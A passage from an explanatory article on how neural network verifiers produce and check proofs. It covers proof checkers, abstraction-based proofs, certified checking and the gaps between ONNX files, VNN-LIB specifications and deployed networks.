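However, much of the work has moved into the checker. In its best configuration, NeuralSAT produced an average of 95 leaves per proof, with about 600 unstable neurons left in the subproblems. Gurobi has to solve each leaf as an integer program, which may require another case-splitting search. A verifier could even submit a tree with no splits, and Gurobi would have to solve the entire query again.

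Gurobi also uses floating-point arithmetic, so a rounding error could make it accept a leaf that contains a counterexample, as the PICID paper points out. Agreement between two different programs is still better evidence than one program's answer, but it is weaker than a contradiction checked in exact arithmetic.

On the aircraft networks, PICID produced 98 proofs that passed checking, while NeuralSAT with APTP produced 58 from its 135 UNSAT answers. The comparison probably puts APTP at a disadvantage, because the format records splits on phases and verifiers can solve these networks without them. Duong and colleagues left the networks out of their own tests for that reason.

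### Proving a smaller network instead

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing neurons before the search begins. In its example, three hidden neurons output 0, 0 and a value between 0.09 and 0.11. The output neuron gives them weights of 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The method replaces the three neurons with a term in the output that may take any value in this range.

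The smaller network can produce every output of the original and some others, so any property that holds for the smaller network also holds for the original. The complete proof consists of a proof tree for the smaller network and a layer-by-layer proof that the ranges cover everything the deleted neurons could contribute. If the smaller network has a counterexample that the original doesn't, the verifier makes the approximation more precise and tries again.

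The researchers have worked out the proof rules for Marabou and for CORA, a verifier that can merge neurons in this way. They have not yet implemented the method, so how much it would shorten proofs is unknown. Wide ranges could cancel the benefit by making the search longer.

### How far proofs lag behind verification

The largest network in the experiments with Farkas multipliers is the digit classifier from the minimisation tests, which has 1,750 ReLUs. APTP reached 3,920 neurons. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN certified properties of VGG-16, whose first layer has 3.2 million neurons. Marabou can attempt much larger networks when it does not produce proofs. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists it as a participant on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

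The main obstacle to checkable proofs is bound propagation, which PICID leaves out because the resulting bounds are hard to prove. In principle, a leaf could store α,β-CROWN's slopes and multipliers, and a checker could repeat the backward pass in exact arithmetic. But the bounds on the hidden neurons need proofs too, and a large image network could require thousands of additional passes.

The competition's organisers aim to eventually require proofs for UNSAT answers. Such proofs would be especially useful for an AI-written verifier like Vibecheck, because a user could check its answers without trusting its code.

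### Checking the checker

A proof checker can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it may repeat the verifier's rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof that it is correct.

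This checker is slower because it uses exact arithmetic, and it does not yet check the bound lemmas that Marabou relies on, which limits it to small networks. Carcara also uses exact arithmetic, and it is widely used and much smaller than PICID, but nobody has formally proved it correct.

Another option is to prove the verifier itself correct and skip the separate proofs. *The Rocq-NN-Roll Prover* (2026) does this, but according to the PICID paper it handles only networks with a few neurons.

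### From the proof to the deployed network

Even a perfect checker shows only that the constraints in the proof have no solution. A program must derive these constraints from the network file, and a bug in that program could lead to a valid proof about a different network.

The network file is also often converted from another format. Developers train the network in software such as PyTorch, then convert it to ONNX, the format most verifiers read. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX does not formally define what its operations mean. Its documentation describes convolution only as an operator that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

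ONNX also does not specify the order of additions, and some software merges layers to run faster. The deployed network may therefore round differently from the one in the proof, which is how the backdoors in the previous section escaped detection. Networks that use only integers avoid part of this problem, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no number becomes too large for its format. Verifying the code that runs the network would be more direct, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that current software verifiers have difficulty with code this large and complex.

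### From the property to what people meant

A property can be too strict, as one of the aircraft properties was. A property that is too weak is harder to notice, because the verifier returns UNSAT and the checker accepts the proof.

The usual specification language, VNN-LIB, makes such mistakes easy because users have to describe a counterexample rather than the property they want. For a digit classifier, a counterexample is an image for which at least one of the nine wrong labels scores as high as the correct one. If the user writes "and" instead of "or" between the nine conditions, a counterexample needs all nine wrong labels to score that high. An UNSAT result then proves only that the correct label never comes last. The error could be hard to spot, since a robustness property that takes one line in mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB.

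The inputs in the specification also have to match those the network receives in use. If a network receives the answer to a yes-or-no question as 1 or 0, the verifier usually allows every value from 0 to 1, including meaningless ones such as 0.97. This is safe for an UNSAT result, but it can produce counterexamples that could never occur. If the surrounding program scales its inputs differently from the specification, the proof may cover the wrong region.

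Cordeiro and colleagues therefore divide the task into three proofs. The first shows that the network has the stated property. The second shows what that property means in real units, such as distances and speeds, once the program has converted the inputs and outputs. The third shows that the whole program then behaves as required. Neural network verifiers provide only the first. The specification language Vehicle helps with the other two. It lets users state the property in real units and exports it to the proof assistant Agda, where they can prove what it implies for the rest of the program.
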